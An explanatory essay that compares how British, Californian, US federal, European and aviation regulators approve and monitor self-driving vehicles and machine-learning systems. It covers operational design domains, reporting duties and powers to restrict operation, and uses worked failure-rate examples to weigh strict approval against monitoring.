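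In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle to drive itself in stated locations and circumstances. The safety principles that guide this decision must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A designated company is then responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test for self-driving. This duty suits changing conditions because the company can't rely on having passed once. The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and to start a permit scheme for passenger services earlier, so much of this system is still untested.

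In the United States, no federal agency approves an operational design domain in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights, not how well a computer drives.

California partly addresses changing conditions through permits. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company defines the operational design domain (ODD) and certifies that its vehicles can't drive themselves outside it. The company also has to explain how a car identifies bad weather that affects its performance, and what the car does next. The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

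For most cars, the company must first complete 50,000 test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain". By the rule of three, driving that distance without a failure would only put an upper limit of 60 per million miles on the failure rate. If night rain made up 1% of the miles, the limit for night rain would be 6,000 per million. The mileage requirement can expose a poor system, but companies need other evidence to show that a system is safe.

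A company needs new approval to add an area or type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, change its operating hours, or remove a restriction such as one on bad weather. Most expanded permits require another 25,000 test miles. These are all changes the company wants to make. It does not have to apply again when a winter is wetter, streets inside the approved area get busier, or its fleet grows, although fleet size contributed to the backlog in the San Francisco blackout.

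California deals more directly with concept shift. Companies must certify that they will update their software by the date a new traffic law or local ordinance takes effect, and that they have a process for keeping maps current. If a car made a right turn on red after a new law banned it, the company would have broken its commitment to update the software.

### What must companies report?

European manufacturers must report critical events without delay. These are collisions that deploy an airbag, cause serious damage or injure someone who needs medical help. Manufacturers have one month to report that a vehicle drove outside its operational design domain (ODD) or failed to reach a safe stop when necessary. An empty car stranded in floodwater might not count as a critical event, but the one-month rule would apply if floods were outside its ODD.

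Of these requirements, the yearly report comes closest to a direct test for distribution shift. According to the European Commission, the report must show that safety in use is consistent with the assessment made before the vehicle went on the market. But the regulation calls for totals per hour or kilometre, which can obscure a seasonal rise in failures. Suppose the invented car fails 1.75 times per million miles in seven months of the year and 4.30 times per million miles in the five wet months. With equal mileage each month, the yearly figure is 2.8. An authority would learn of the increase late and couldn't tell from the yearly figure how high the rate was in the wet months.

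The California DMV requires quarterly reports on mileage and immobilised cars, which could reveal another backlog like the one during the blackout. Companies must also send the DMV their federal crash reports, and a copy of any safety-defect report on the day they file it. If a police officer issues a notice that a car has broken a traffic rule, the DMV must receive it within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger to others.

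The mileage rule requires a total for each vehicle but no breakdown by weather, light or traffic. The DMV can therefore calculate how often cars get stuck per mile overall, but not whether the rate is higher in rain. It can request details of particular incidents, including the software version and any departure from the ODD, but these don't show how many miles cars drove in the same conditions without incident.

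### Who can narrow or stop operation?

California's DMV has the most flexible powers. It can reduce a fleet, shorten its hours, require a human in the car, or remove an area, type of road or kind of weather from the permitted conditions. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard. A company can ask for a hearing, though an immediate restriction stays in force while it waits. The DMV used its powers in November to restrict Waymo's freeway driving until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The deployment rules set no minimum amount of evidence for lifting a restriction, so the DMV has to judge each proposed fix itself.

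Local officials can act even faster by sending electronic messages that close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Since July 2026, companies have had to direct their fleets to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. This could keep cars out of a street flooded by a burst main. But it works only once an official knows about the flood, and it adds to the number of cars that may need help at the same time.

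The federal recall system takes effect after somebody identifies a safety defect. A defect can surface because the environment changed, but NHTSA has to show only that the defect poses an unreasonable risk, whatever the original tests found. Companies can also narrow the ODD as a temporary remedy, as Waymo did when it tightened its weather limits after the San Antonio flood.

After a recall, NHTSA requires eight quarterly reports and three annual ones, which mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That is useful when owners have to visit a garage, but a robotaxi company can update its whole fleet in days. The reports can then show that every car has the new software without showing whether the software works.

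US federal recall law is also the main safeguard for systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving. A human driver has to supervise these systems, so they don't need California's permit for driverless cars, and no regulator approves their operational design domain (the conditions they are designed to operate in), including whether it covers glare or fog.

In Europe, the certificate for a manufacturer's safety management lasts at most three years. The approval authority can check compliance at any time and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major faults that the company doesn't fix immediately. The vehicle may then lose its approval too. These powers give the authority strong leverage over a badly run company, but they are poorly suited to dealing with a single dangerous road or week of storms. Member states can deal with those under their own traffic laws.

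### Machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA asks developers to define the operational design domain (ODD) and show that their data are complete and representative of it. The system should also check whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. Checking the distribution could reveal that a permitted condition, such as light haze, had become more common, which a simple limit on each condition would not detect.

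EASA also expects developers to record data in service and compare them with targets and thresholds set in advance. If a design assumption no longer holds, the agency can impose changes or operating limits through an airworthiness directive, a binding order covering an aircraft type. EASA's machine-learning guidance isn't binding, and in November 2025 the agency proposed more formal specifications.

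Aviation has less experience with software failure rates than its reputation suggests. Pai explains that the prevailing guidelines deliberately avoid giving conventional software a failure probability, and developers instead follow a stricter process when an error would have worse consequences. Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components, but says current guidance does not explain how to derive them from an aircraft's safety objectives. For example, a failure with minor effects may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours, but the error rate this allows also depends on exposure, as in the earlier example of No Entry signs.

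### Should approval or monitoring carry more weight?

The first argument for strict approval is that people outside the car never agreed to take part in a test. Monitoring often detects a problem only after it has put someone in danger, and identical software can repeat the same mistake across a fleet. Monitoring is also least informative when a fleet is small. In the invented example, a fleet driving 17 million miles a month would see an obvious rise when the wet season began, from about 30 failures a month to 73. A fleet driving 100,000 miles a month would go from one failure every six months to one every two or three, and the season could end before anyone noticed the change.

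Supporters of monitoring can reply that no approval test can measure very rare failures before the software changes or anticipate next year's traffic. The UN drafters leaned toward this view. At a meeting reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, similarly calls the rules a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

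Monitoring deserves more weight for distribution shift, since an authority can't inspect next winter's driving in advance. Approval should still be strict, because floods, roadworks and police directing traffic are foreseeable, and an authority can require tests of all three before a service opens. Waymo's cars had permission to use California's freeways when they entered closed lanes, so approval did not prevent that failure. Monitoring revealed it, but cars were still entering closures almost six months after the first Bay Area incidents.

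Approval can also make later monitoring more effective. If the company and the authority agree beforehand that, say, three entries into closed lanes will suspend freeway driving, they won't have to negotiate the limit after the third entry. UL 4600 and EASA's guidance both call for similar thresholds. Each threshold must be supported by mileage data for each condition, which neither the European totals nor California's mileage rule guarantees.

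### Should companies define their own ODD?

A claim that a car is safe means little unless it specifies the conditions in which it applies, and the developer knows most about where its system works. A company that restricts its first service to dry daytime streets can gather evidence there before it tries rain. If an authority imposed one broad operational design domain (ODD) on every developer, cars might have to drive in conditions they weren't ready for.

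A company can improve its safety record by excluding conditions its cars handle badly from the ODD. European law gives it an incentive to do so, because the comparison with human drivers covers only situations within the ODD. In the wetter of the two invented mixes, night rain accounts for 6% of driving, and the car fails 4.30 times per million miles overall. If the company excludes night rain, the rate for the remaining driving is 2.02, although the software is the same.

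The cars achieve that full improvement only if they stay out of night rain. If they still do a tenth of their former night-rain driving because showers start during journeys, the rate for all their driving is about 2.26, and 11% of their failures happen outside the ODD. A company that published only its record inside the ODD would leave those failures out. The European duty to report driving outside the ODD makes them harder to conceal. California's requirement that cars be incapable of such driving would prevent them if engineers could meet it perfectly, but the Atlanta flood shows why they can't always do so.

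An ODD can also omit hard conditions by accident. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the ODD from recorded data, which would make its boundary reproducible and keep known unacceptable conditions outside it. But the company would still choose which recordings to use and how to label them, and if its fleet had never driven in snow, the ODD would not include snow.

Companies should therefore be free to propose a narrow ODD, provided they disclose what it leaves out. An authority could compare the proposal with local weather and traffic records and publish the share of the year that the ODD excludes. In the invented city, residents would learn that the service stops for 6% of normal driving, and the company would have to report how often its cars were still caught in rain.
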